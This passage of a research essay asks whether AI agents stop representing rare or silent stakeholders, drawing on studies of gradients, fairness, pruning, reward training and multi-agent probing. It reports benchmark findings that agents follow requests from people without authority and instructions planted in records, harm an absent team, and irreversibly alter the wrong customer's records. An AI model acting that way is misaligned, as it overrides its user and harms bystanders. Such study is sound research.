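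Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, study toy models and provide some evidence from real language models. They controlled how many features the toy models stored by adjusting weight decay. With strong decay, the network stored only the most frequent features. When they reversed the decay so that it encouraged directions of length 1, the network stored nearly all the features, though the less frequent ones overlapped more. A firm could therefore cause or prevent the loss of a rare feature by changing a training setting that appears unrelated to stakeholders.

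They then examined the output layers of four families of open language models, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. These layers have to distinguish more than 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) using at most a few thousand dimensions. The models appeared to store all their tokens, and the average squared overlap between tokens fell roughly in proportion to 1/m as the width m increased. In the toy models, around m²/2 features could have nearly separate directions. At a width of 2,000, that would be 2 million features, far more than the number of tokens.

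Large models, then, seem to have enough space for tokens. But training directly rewards a language model for predicting each token, including rare ones, which favors storing them all. Unlike the token "asleep", the fact that someone on this street is asleep now is something the model would have to infer and keep in an earlier layer, and Liu and colleagues did not measure those layers.

Greater width gives an agent room for more features, but no reason to represent those that don't affect its reward. If complaints reduce the reward even slightly, a larger dispatch agent may eventually have room for residents after representing every more valuable feature. But residents have zero importance if their complaints don't affect the reward. In the model that Scherlis and colleagues analyze, a feature with zero importance gets no capacity at any width, because any response to it would only add error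 to the output.

Width can still matter if the agent is also trained on a task that requires information about residents, such as reconstructing street video. A narrow network might use all its capacity for traffic, while a wide one could also represent the lit windows. The extra width would then help residents, but only because the firm had trained the agent to predict something besides its reward.

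## How rare groups fare in training

The fifth premise is that an agent gets few updates about a rare party in a finite amount of training. Fairness researchers have tested a similar claim by measuring how well networks perform on groups that make up a small part of their training data. The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2022. Most used image classifiers that are small by today's standards, and newer work on language models and reinforcement learning has confirmed only some of their findings.

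### A group's share of the gradient

Training usually minimizes the average loss, so the gradient is a weighted sum over groups:

∇L = Σ π_g ∇L_g

Here π_g is group g's share of the data and L_g is its average loss. Suppose a network predicts whether a delivery will disturb someone. With the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, each example pushes the network's output score toward the right answer by e, which is 1 minus the probability the network gave that answer. If e_g is the average of e in group g, the group's share of the total push is π_g e_g / Σ π_h e_h, where the sum covers all groups h.

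| Error on common deliveries | Error on rare deliveries | Rare group's share of the push if it is 1% of the data | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 48% | 8% |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 90% | 47% |

At first the network is equally wrong about every group, so each group's share of the gradient equals its share of the data. As the network gets better at common deliveries, rare ones account for a larger share of the remaining error.

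This offsets rarity only partly. For a group that makes up 1% of the data, the push is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 at the start and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 in the third row, so it less than doubles. The group's share grows mainly because the push from common deliveries falls from 0.495 to about 0.01. That fall may never happen if the same network also predicts star ratings, because ratings depend partly on customers' moods and the errors on them stay large. These errors mostly cancel out over many deliveries, but in any one update they can outweigh the rare group's push.

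A small push also makes learning slow. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* with a toy problem in which each class has its own parameters. After t steps of size α, the error in the parameters of a class with frequency π is (1 − απ)ᵗ times its initial value. With α = 1, removing 99% of this error takes one step for a class that makes up 99% of the data, about 460 steps for a class that makes up 1%, and about 4,600 for one that makes up 0.1%.

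The choice of training algorithm can largely remove this delay. Adam, a standard algorithm for training language models, scales each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so small gradients can still produce substantial steps. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model, plain gradient descent made little or no progress on rare words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency.

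### A weaker offset for agents trained by reward

When a network learns from labels, the examples it gets most wrong change it the most. Policies that learn from reward lack this advantage, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for tasks that end in success or failure. If p is the probability of success on some input, the gradient is ∇p/p in likelihood training and ∇p in ordinary reinforcement learning. Dividing by p gives more weight to inputs on which the model rarely succeeds.

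Suppose the dispatch agent should tell couriers to walk past sleepers and does so with probability p. For a simple choice between two actions, ∇p is proportional to p(1 − p).

| Probability of the right choice | Push from a label | Push from reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

An agent that almost always tells couriers to ride seldom finds out that walking earns more, so training corrects its policy more weakly as its choices get worse. Training still corrects reward predictions like MuZero's most strongly where their errors are largest.

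Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each prompt several times and the algorithm compares the rewards. If every attempt earns the same reward, the prompt provides no signal. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calculates that eight attempts include both successes and failures 99.2% of the time when the success rate is 50%, but only 33.7% of the time when it is 5%. For a success rate of 1%, the same formula gives 7.7%. So if 10,000 of a million prompts concern people who are asleep, and the model succeeds on 1% of its attempts at them, only about 770 of those prompts provide any signal.

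Prompts without a signal are common. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports them in 58.77% of the steps of a training run on math problems, and the proportion rose during the run. Some of these prompts were presumably problems that the model always solved. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that on problems the model always fails, the KL penalty still changes the model and may cause it to drift or unlearn.

Rare events also produce noisy gradients. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that if the reward is zero unless a certain event occurs, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient from one attempt is at most the square root of the event's probability. For penalties that occur once in 1,000 deliveries, this is about 0.03, so the agent needs roughly 1,000 deliveries before the signal can match the noise. The size of the penalty cancels out of the ratio, which supports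 the premise that having few complaints is a problem however large the penalty for each one. A larger penalty does, however, make complaints easier to distinguish from the noise in star ratings.

The difficulty comes partly from training with gradients. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet and André (2021) studied agents that had to find a partner willing to cooperate. Gradient methods struggled when such partners were rare, but rarity did not affect an evolution strategy, which tries out variations of the whole policy.

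A group's influence also depends on more than how often it appears in training. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained language models on several tasks that they sampled equally often, but the squared size of the gradient was up to 33 times as large for some tasks as for others. In one experiment, basic arithmetic had by far the largest gradients even after the model had almost stopped improving at it. Including as many examples about residents as about customers would therefore not guarantee the two groups equal influence.

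### High averages and poor results for rare groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) gave the classic demonstration in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They created a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, and trained a network to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. About 95% of the training images showed a bird on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 showed a waterbird on land.

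The network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst. Another network learned to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. Its accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

Both networks got at least 99.9% of the worst group's training images right, so they had received enough updates to fit the rare examples. But what they had learned did not carry over well to new ones. A rare group can therefore suffer from having few examples even when training is long enough to fit all of them.

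Shorter training gives more direct support to the premise about updates. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training on Waterbirds early, the network scored 93.8% on average but 6.7% in the worst group, and it got only 7.1% of that group's training images right. A strong penalty on large parameters, which prevented the network from fitting everything, also sacrificed the worst group. It scored 21.3%, compared with an average of 95.7%. On a language task, though, stopping early barely affected worst-group accuracy. (Their remedy, group distributionally robust optimization, trains for the group with the highest loss.)

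Newer work still finds that good averages can hide failures on rare groups, and *ProME* (2026) starts from this problem. Existing remedies can also be fragile. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up a minority group in Waterbirds, and most methods then lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. The dispatch agent would face a similar change if it learned about the few sleepers in one district and then encountered different sleepers in another.

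However, helping the worst group does not have to hurt the others. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) varied the mix of training data and found that average accuracy across groups, with each group weighted equally, tended to rise with worst-group accuracy.

### What pruning removes

Pruning sets many of a network's parameters to zero so that it takes less compute to run. Researchers can use it to see what a network loses when it has less capacity.

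In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each of several pruning levels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes. Removing 90% of the parameters reduced average accuracy only from 76.68% to 72.60%. But accuracy on 637 of the classes changed by significantly more or less than the average, and the losses were more concentrated than the gains.

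Some of the affected images were poorly labeled or ambiguous rather than simply rare. Human reviewers judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the others, and saw multiple objects in 59%, compared with 40% of the others. In part, pruning removed the ability to guess which label an ambiguous image had received.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA and removed 95% of the parameters. The false positive rate, meaning the share of people without blond hair whom the networks classified as blond, rose by 49.54% for men and by 6.32% for women. The researchers link this difference to the rarity of blond men and conclude that compression preserves overall performance by sacrificing performance on rare attributes.

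The full figures support a weaker conclusion. The rates after pruning in this table follow from the paper's baseline rates and percentage changes.

| | Men, before and after pruning | Women, before and after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| People without blond hair whom the networks called blond | 0.93% → 1.39% | 4.12% → 4.38% |
| Blond people whom the networks missed | 62.7% → 67.9% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.37% → 2.95% | 7.15% → 8.91% |

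The 49.54% increase is for non-blond men, who are not rare in the dataset. Blond men are the rare group. Their error rate was already much higher than that of blond women before pruning, but pruning raised it by fewer percentage points than it did for blond women. Total error rose by about a quarter for both men and women.

Recent results for language models further challenge the idea that compression removes rare information first. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and tested the compressed models on PopQA, a set of factual questions about famous and obscure subjects. The compressed models answered more questions about famous subjects correctly, but kept a larger proportion of their original accuracy on obscure ones. The pattern was less consistent on a second dataset.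 One possible explanation for the PopQA result is that the models knew few obscure facts to begin with, and some of their correct answers were guesses that a compressed model could still make.

The older finding that averages hide large changes has held up better. In the same study, mild compression made 22% to 35% of previously correct PopQA answers wrong, although standard measures showed little damage. On a test of gender stereotypes, heavy pruning reduced one model's preference for stereotypical answers by 53.1 percentage points on questions about secretaries, but by only 2.2 points overall. The figure for secretaries has a wide margin of error.

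Whether compression makes models less fair depends on the method and how heavily developers apply it. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, found slight increases in stereotypes and unfairness when models stored numbers less precisely, especially at aggressive settings. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites earlier evidence that moderate pruning need not increase bias, but disparities between groups can emerge under heavy pruning.

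### When badly served people leave

A dataset's groups can also change size over time. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe a loop in which people whom a system serves badly stop using it, and developers then retrain it on data from those who remain. For each group,

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

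Suppose the delivery firm has an app for reporting noise and retrains its agent every month on the reports. Some users sleep at night, while others work night shifts and sleep by day. The agent cannot tell the two groups apart, so it has to compromise between them. Each month, 100 new people from each group join, and the share of a group that quits equals the agent's error rate for that group. Suppose also the compromise with the lowest average error gives each group an error rate of 0.8 times the square of the other group's share of users.

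With 500 users in each group, both error rates are 20%. Each month 100 people leave each group and 100 join, so nothing changes. Now suppose that, by chance, there are 520 night sleepers and 480 day sleepers:

1. The firm retrains the agent to minimize average error, which now favors night sleepers slightly.
2. The error rate becomes 18% for night sleepers and 22% for day sleepers, so more day sleepers quit.
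3. The next month's data contain fewer day sleepers, so retraining favors night sleepers more.
4. The gap in error rates widens, and the cycle repeats.

| Month | Night sleepers using the app | Day sleepers using the app | Error for night sleepers | Error for day sleepers | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 480 | 18% | 22% | 20% |
| 10 | 630 | 388 | 12% | 31% | 19% |
| 15 | 823 | 276 | 5% | 45% | 15% |
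| 20 | 1,173 | 183 | 1% | 60% | 9% |

The firm would see its average error fall by more than half while the agent became much worse for day sleepers. The number of day sleepers eventually levels off at about 125, because 100 new ones still join each month. But if others hear about the problem and nobody new joins, an error rate of 80% reduces 125 users to 25, then 5, then 1, and the group practically disappears from the data.

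Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a similar case. Two groups started out equal in size and accuracy, and each gained 1,000 new users per round. After 500 rounds, the data contained almost nobody from one group.

The loop occurs only if poor service drives people away and helping one group harms the other enough. An agent that could tell night sleepers from day sleepers could serve both, and the groups would stay balanced. The smaller group also does not always lose. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) gives simulated examples in which some fairness rules marginalize the larger group, while a rule that equalizes the groups' losses sustains both.

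Hashimoto and colleagues also trained autocomplete systems on tweets with different proportions of African American English and Standard American English, and asked 1,000 participants whether they would keep using the system they had tried. They used the answers to simulate what would happen over time. The answers make the assumption about quitting more plausible, but the simulation does not show that the loop occurs in a real service.

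Residents who never used the delivery service can't quit it, but they still drop out of the data if they stop complaining. The agent would then receive fewer penalties for the same amount of noise, so its reward would rise as the evidence of harm disappeared.

### What retraining the last layer recovers

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) report the result that most complicates the claim about agents in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks in the usual way on datasets with rare groups. Then they replaced the last layer, which turns the network's features into an answer, with a new one trained on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. They left the rest of the network unchanged.

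| Task | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (relations between sentences) | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The new layer could only use information that the earlier layers already carried, so the original networks had kept much of what they needed to classify the rare groups but had given it too little weight in their answers. Poor performance on a rare group is therefore weak evidence that a network has dropped information.

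One network was trained on bird images that never showed a bird on the "wrong" background. It got only 38.4% of the worst group right on ordinary test images, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. A network trained on balanced data scored 94.7% on the gray images.

These networks had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the digit always predicted the label, the networks relied on it completely and got 0% accuracy on the worst group. With a new last layer, they could still identify the bottom object accurately if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. When the digit predicted the label only 99% of the time, the few exceptions were enough to make the networks learn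 to distinguish cars from trucks too.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer re-training on medical data. They found that it could improve worst-group accuracy, but that the retrained networks still relied on misleading cues.

Rare stakeholders also differ from rare birds in how much of the training data helps the network learn the features they need. A bird's shape helps classify every image, so the network can learn it from all the training data, but whether a resident is asleep matters only on the few deliveries that pass that resident. A network can therefore have excellent features for birds on unusual backgrounds and none for residents. The result applies best to stakeholders who need the agent to recognize something that also helps it serve everyone else. For example, an agent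 that recognizes narrow streets because scooters slow down there could use the same feature to protect pedestrians.

### When the agent's actions determine its data

A dispatch agent's choices determine which streets couriers pass and whether they ride or walk, whereas a classifier's choices do not affect which images it sees. Retraining the agent's last layer on a balanced dataset would therefore require data from actions it does not normally choose, as well as records of who was asleep. Complaints alone would not provide those records, because many people who wake up never complain.

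The new last layer would also change the agent's behavior, and thus the situations it encounters. If couriers started using quiet back streets they had rarely visited, features that worked on the main roads might not be good enough there. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the test images fixed, so this problem did not arise in their experiments.

Getting good at avoiding a harm can also make an agent forget what it has learned about it. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes game-playing agents that received large penalties for catastrophic actions but never entirely stopped taking them. Tests with learning and random actions turned off suggested that forgetting was the cause. After one agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action in a given situation still varied between about one in a billion and 0.3. A dispatch agent whose couriers have all been on foot for a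 long time runs the same risk if it trains only on recent deliveries.

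## What reward training does to a language model's knowledge of people

A dispatch agent that learns from reward alone might never learn that people sleep. Today's leading agents, however, are built on language models, which learned about nearly every kind of stakeholder by predicting text before they received any reward. Such an agent can literally stop modeling someone, since it has knowledge to lose. Reward training could remove that knowledge, leave it in place but unused, or leave both the knowledge and its use intact.

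### What a model knows before any reward

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. People who rarely affect a delivery firm's reward can appear often in that text. A model predicts noise complaints, posts by night-shift workers and letters to landlords better if it has information about when people sleep and what wakes them. A prediction error in these texts counts as much as an error anywhere else, whatever reward the model receives later.

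Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, the imitation step that RLHF also begins with, and continues with reinforcement learning. Suppose the delivery firm builds its dispatch agent this way, with star ratings as the reward. The model can at first explain why a scooter under a bedroom window at midnight is a problem, but it might lose that ability after a million rewarded deliveries.

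Networks forget because different abilities share the same parameters. During pretraining, an update that damages the model's knowledge of sleep raises its error on the next text about sleep, and training repairs the damage. Once the firm trains the model only on dispatching, the training data no longer includes those texts. An update that improves dispatching can then damage the older knowledge without raising the training error, so training doesn't repair it. Mixing old texts into the new training, which researchers call rehearsal, allows training to repair the damage again.

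### How much reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning seems to change a language model less than supervised fine-tuning does. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the parameters unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. More than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning left 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's parameters unchanged.

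Part of this result comes from rounding. The models stored their parameters in bfloat16, a format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a parameter of 1 has no effect. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, saw the same pattern in their own models. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the models performed just as well, but no parameters stayed unchanged. Reinforcement learning had made many changes too small for bfloat16 to record.

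Small changes can still do damage, so Shenfeld and colleagues also measured forgetting directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on math, chemistry or software tool use, then tested it on older abilities such as common sense, general knowledge and coding. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left the older ones nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with a greater loss of older abilities.

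Forgetting depended mostly on how much training had changed the model's outputs, measured as the KL divergence between the original and trained models on prompts from the new task. This explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. In the image network, the size of the parameter change explained only 34% to 58%. Outputs change less under reinforcement learning because the model learns from answers it already tends to give.

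Supervised fine-tuning can also protect older abilities, so the protection does not come from reward itself. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose fine-tuning labels as close as possible to the image network's original outputs, the network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. A result from Mukherjee and colleagues also supports this. In one case, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the parameters unchanged.

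Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, in an idealized setting with a pass-or-fail reward, training ends at the policy closest to the original model among those that always pass. If the model can represent any policy, this means discarding the answers that fail and keeping the rest in their original proportions. Suppose half of the dispatch agent's plans initially keep couriers away from sleepers, and the other half are on time 60% of the time. The reward is 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 otherwise.

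| How often plans that avoid sleepers are on time | Share of plans that avoid sleepers after training |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 6% | 9% |
| Never | 0% |

So training selects against the habit only if the habit delays deliveries. In practice, the habit may disappear even when it causes no delay, because reinforcement learning can narrow a model's output to a few answers.

These percentages describe only the agent's plans, so they don't show whether it still knows who is asleep. The tests of older abilities were too broad to show this either.

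### Knowledge that no longer reaches the answer

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested factual knowledge by copying activations between base models, which have had only pretraining, and their post-trained versions. Copying from a base model to its post-trained version almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training apparently added new representations of facts and left the old ones usable.

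Like the image classifiers that recovered after last-layer retraining, a language model can retain knowledge while that knowledge has less influence on what it says. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gave six base models and their post-trained versions German texts and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers separated them poorly and often rated human texts as more likely than AI texts to come from an AI. On average, post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity, a measure of how well they separate the two kinds of text, by 0.34 standard deviations.

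Post-training can also help a model use what it already knows. Laubrock tested whether models could judge the truth of statements with and without a negation. Probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers.

This is good evidence that a language model can stop using information it still has, and later start using it again. It is weaker evidence that reward causes the change, because in the two models whose developers had published snapshots from every stage, the authorship answers changed during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. Authorship and truth are also properties of a text, and a model might treat its knowledge of a person, such as a sleeping neighbor, differently.

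### Predicting what people will do

Post-training has a large effect on a language model's knowledge of how people behave. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. They tested how well the models predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games, such as whether to accept an offer or trust a seller. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

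Which model did better depended on whether the players had a history. In the first round of the bargaining game, post-trained models did better in 61 comparisons and base models in 32. From the second round on, base models led by 82 to 4. Post-trained models also did better on single-round games, by 57 to 14, and on choices between lotteries, by 62 to 28.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this pattern to what human raters approve of. Post-training favors fair and cooperative answers, which resemble what people do in a simple, isolated choice, but people who have dealt with each other for a while also bluff and retaliate. A dispatch agent built on a post-trained model might therefore expect a resident whose three complaints were ignored to send a fourth polite one, even though the resident is about to call the city.

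The researchers conclude that the knowledge is still there, since general forgetting would have hurt the post-trained models on every kind of game. That is plausible, but they didn't examine the models' internals. If the knowledge does survive, simply asking for it isn't enough to bring it out. When the prompt asked for a prediction of what a human would do, the base models still won by 105 to 3. In bargaining, the gap in correlation with human choices was also wider for larger models, rising from 0.22 for those with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. Post-training here usually combined supervised fine-tuning with preference training, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap is due to reward.

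Reward can also strengthen a model's reasoning about people when success depends on that reasoning. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about what others believe or intend, using datasets they had checked for superficial clues to the answer. Reinforcement learning with explicit reasoning beat supervised fine-tuning by 10% on the complex, higher-order questions. A dispatch agent trained on star ratings is not trained on such questions about residents.

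### Moral consideration before and after reward

Few studies measure concern for a neglected party before and after reinforcement learning. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) measured concern for animals, which never rate an answer. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model already given extra training on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They trained copies of it on general helpfulness or on coding, and scored all the models on the ANIMA benchmark. In one question, a rancher wants to deal with wild horses that have overrun the property, and an answer that covers only the logistics of culling scores zero.

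| Training after the compassion texts | ANIMA score on 30 English questions |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on coding | 65.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on helpfulness | 35.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on coding | 30.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness | 15.4% |

Reinforcement learning did more damage with 1,500 prompts than supervised fine-tuning did with 5,000 examples, which seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that it forgets less. But they rewarded correctness and compared models that were equally good at the new task. Seawell and colleagues used reward models trained on human preferences, which may give answers lower scores for mentioning animals when the user didn't ask about them. In that case the reward opposes concern for animals, just as it opposes the concern in the lower rows of the table about late deliveries.

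The drop may not be specific to animals. On a broader test of moral reasoning in three languages, the two models trained by reinforcement learning scored 28.0% and 25.9%, about half the scores of the two fine-tuned models. Perhaps reinforcement learning had made their answers worse in general. The helpfulness and coding runs also used different reward models, so the difference in their results may not come from the subject matter. Without probes, researchers can't tell from a low score whether a model no longer represents animal suffering or has learned not to mention it.

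Concern for animals can also fade without reward training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), training on 3,000 documents raised the ANIMA score to 77%, compared with 40% for instruction-tuning approaches. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction-tuning. This fits a lack of rehearsal, although a value learned from a few thousand documents may be more fragile than knowledge that appears throughout pretraining.

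How well a preference survives training is hard to predict, even when the reward doesn't oppose it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models trained to favor cheese and to favor America. After reinforcement learning on harmless prompts, the preference for cheese remained at 90.0% to 99.7%, while the preference for America ended up between 18.8% and 89.0%. If concern for residents behaved like the preference for America, the firm could train it away by accident.

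### People who speak up

An agent doesn't need to remember someone who has just sent it a message. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, used a benchmark called BACKDROP to test how agents react to such people. BACKDROP is built on 618 tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and similar purposes. Each task has a clean version and versions with an added problem. In one of these, someone other than the user asks the agent to change the task. For example, the user wants a particular new password, and a contact emails to suggest a different one. The agent fails if it uses the contact's password.

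Across 16 models, these messages made the agents fail an average of 42.2% of the tasks they otherwise passed, compared with 9.7% for instructions planted in a record, such as an email made to look like a company's. When all the problems were present at once and the agent had read the person's message, it did what the person asked in 46.2% of runs.

More capable models' pass rates tended to fall further when a task included a message. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 96.6% of the clean tasks and 45.6% of those with a message, while the weakest model fell only from 33.1% to 25.9%. GPT-6 Astra was a partial exception, dropping from 90.8% to 66.7%. So capable agents still notice other people and, if anything, give too much weight to those with no authority over the task.

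However, an agent can follow a request without modeling what its sender needs, because the request is already in the agent's input. The agents followed requests at similar rates whoever sent them, which suggests that they were responding to an instruction more than to a particular person. If a resident texts "please use the other street tonight," the dispatch agent might therefore reroute the scooters past a neighbor who is asleep and has sent no message.

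### People and animals who say nothing

Evidence about silent bystanders is thin. The 2026 evaluations tested finished models, so they can't show what reward training changed. The most detailed one is about animals. No published study seems to follow a model's representation of silent bystanders from pretraining through reinforcement learning.

The evaluation with animals is TAC, which Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) describe in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*. An agent has to book an outing for a user who sounds enthusiastic and doesn't mention animals. For instance, a user in Seville who wants an authentic local spectacle could go to a bullfight or a flamenco show. Choosing at random would avoid harm to animals 65% of the time, and none of the ten models did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest with 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 19%.

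These scores don't prove that the models disregard animals more than a human travel agent would, because the researchers had no human results for comparison. They also deliberately made the harmful option the best match for the request, so an agent that books whatever fits best would score below 65% too.

In a second version of the test, the system prompt described the travel company as favoring outings that are good for "the people, animals, and places" involved, without naming any activity to avoid. The share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. GPT-5.5 was among the models that gained most, while GPT-4.1 still reached only 54%. Brazilek and colleagues note that newer models may just be better at following instructions, but to follow this one, a model has to recognize that a bullfight hurts the bull. Most of the models therefore had this knowledge but didn't use it under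 the default instructions.

Pretraining may give some silent parties more weight than others. The agents avoided harm 83% of the time when the harmful choice was swimming with dolphins in Hawaii, but only 1% of the time when it was visiting a marine park in Orlando. Across the 13 scenarios, they avoided harm more often when animal welfare made up a larger share of what people publicly write and search for about an activity (a rank correlation of 0.58). The total amount of such discussion was a weaker predictor. Marine parks attract plenty of criticism, but far more of the text about them concerns visits and tickets. The result is tentative because there were so few scenarios. If it holds, pretraining can also lead a model to give little weight to a party's interests, before any reward training, when most of the text about an activity concerns other things.

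Researchers have studied silent people less than they have studied animals. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) examined AI agents that do favors for each other. On tasks with a hidden trap, 43.7% of the favors they completed harmed an absent team, although a harmless alternative always existed. By default, the agents could not see the team's losses.

Sometimes the problem lies entirely in the agent's inputs. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes customer service agents that look up an account when two customers match the search. If the lookup returned only the wrong customer or listed that customer first, agents often changed that person's records, sometimes irreversibly. Showing the agent every match reduced the errors. Better training would be an odd remedy, since the agents could take the other customer into account once they had a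 sign that there was one. The delivery firm's language model may likewise know a lot about sleep but still need an input that shows who is asleep.

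## When agents model other agents and when they do not

An agent usually gains more from knowing about the parties it meets often, so it is hard to tell whether frequency or usefulness determines which parties it models. Multi-agent experiments can help separate the two because researchers can vary which parties an agent meets and how it can respond to them, then look for information about those parties in its activations.

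### Partners with fixed roles

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to cover three landmarks on a flat surface. The agents share one reward, which is highest when each landmark has an agent close to it and no agents collide. Each agent observes its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. It does not observe where the other two intend to go, but if it can infer this, it can head for the landmark they will leave free.

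After the agents had trained for 100,000 episodes, a linear probe on one agent's first hidden layer could predict which landmark each partner would end up covering with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The probe was less accurate on the agent's raw inputs or second hidden layer, and no better than chance on its actions. The first layer had therefore made the partners' destinations easier to predict than they were from the inputs.

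In every training episode, the researchers shuffled the order in which partners appeared in these agents' inputs, so an agent could not assume that the partner listed first would behave like the one listed first in earlier episodes.

Without shuffling, the agents settled into fixed roles. In one training run, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which each landmark had exactly one agent. The other two agents each covered one particular landmark about 75% of the time. A probe could score well by always predicting each agent's most common landmark, so its accuracy was weak evidence of what the networks represented.

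Matiisen and colleagues therefore tested these agents with unfamiliar partners. They grouped one trained agent with two scripted ones that always went straight to their own landmarks.

| Landmark left free for the trained agent | Episodes in which all three landmarks had an agent |
|---|---|
| Its favorite | 65–78% |
| One it covered about a quarter of the time | 28–42% |
| One it almost never covered | 2–5% |

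The agents succeeded in 48% of episodes with their usual partners. This figure comes from a single training run, but the other runs showed a similar pattern. The trained agent could always see where the scripted partners were, yet it rarely went to an unfamiliar landmark, even when that was the only one left.

Shuffling largely removed the gap, so agents did about equally well with familiar and scripted partners. Training each agent with several versions of its partners made the trained agents more successful with each other, but not with partners they had not trained with.

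The partners were present in every episode, so lack of contact cannot explain the fixed roles. The partners also had a large effect on the reward, since an agent could not cover three landmarks alone. But if a partner always goes to landmark 3, predicting its destination each time adds nothing to the reward, however much the partner contributes. Similarly, a dispatch agent that has always worked with the same courier in the north of the city might do well without tracking the courier's location, until the courier changes districts.

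*Remembering The Markov Property In Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and Zamboni, 2025) argues that much of the success of current methods for training cooperative agents comes from the agents learning simple conventions that bypass observation and memory, instead of learning to reason about one another.

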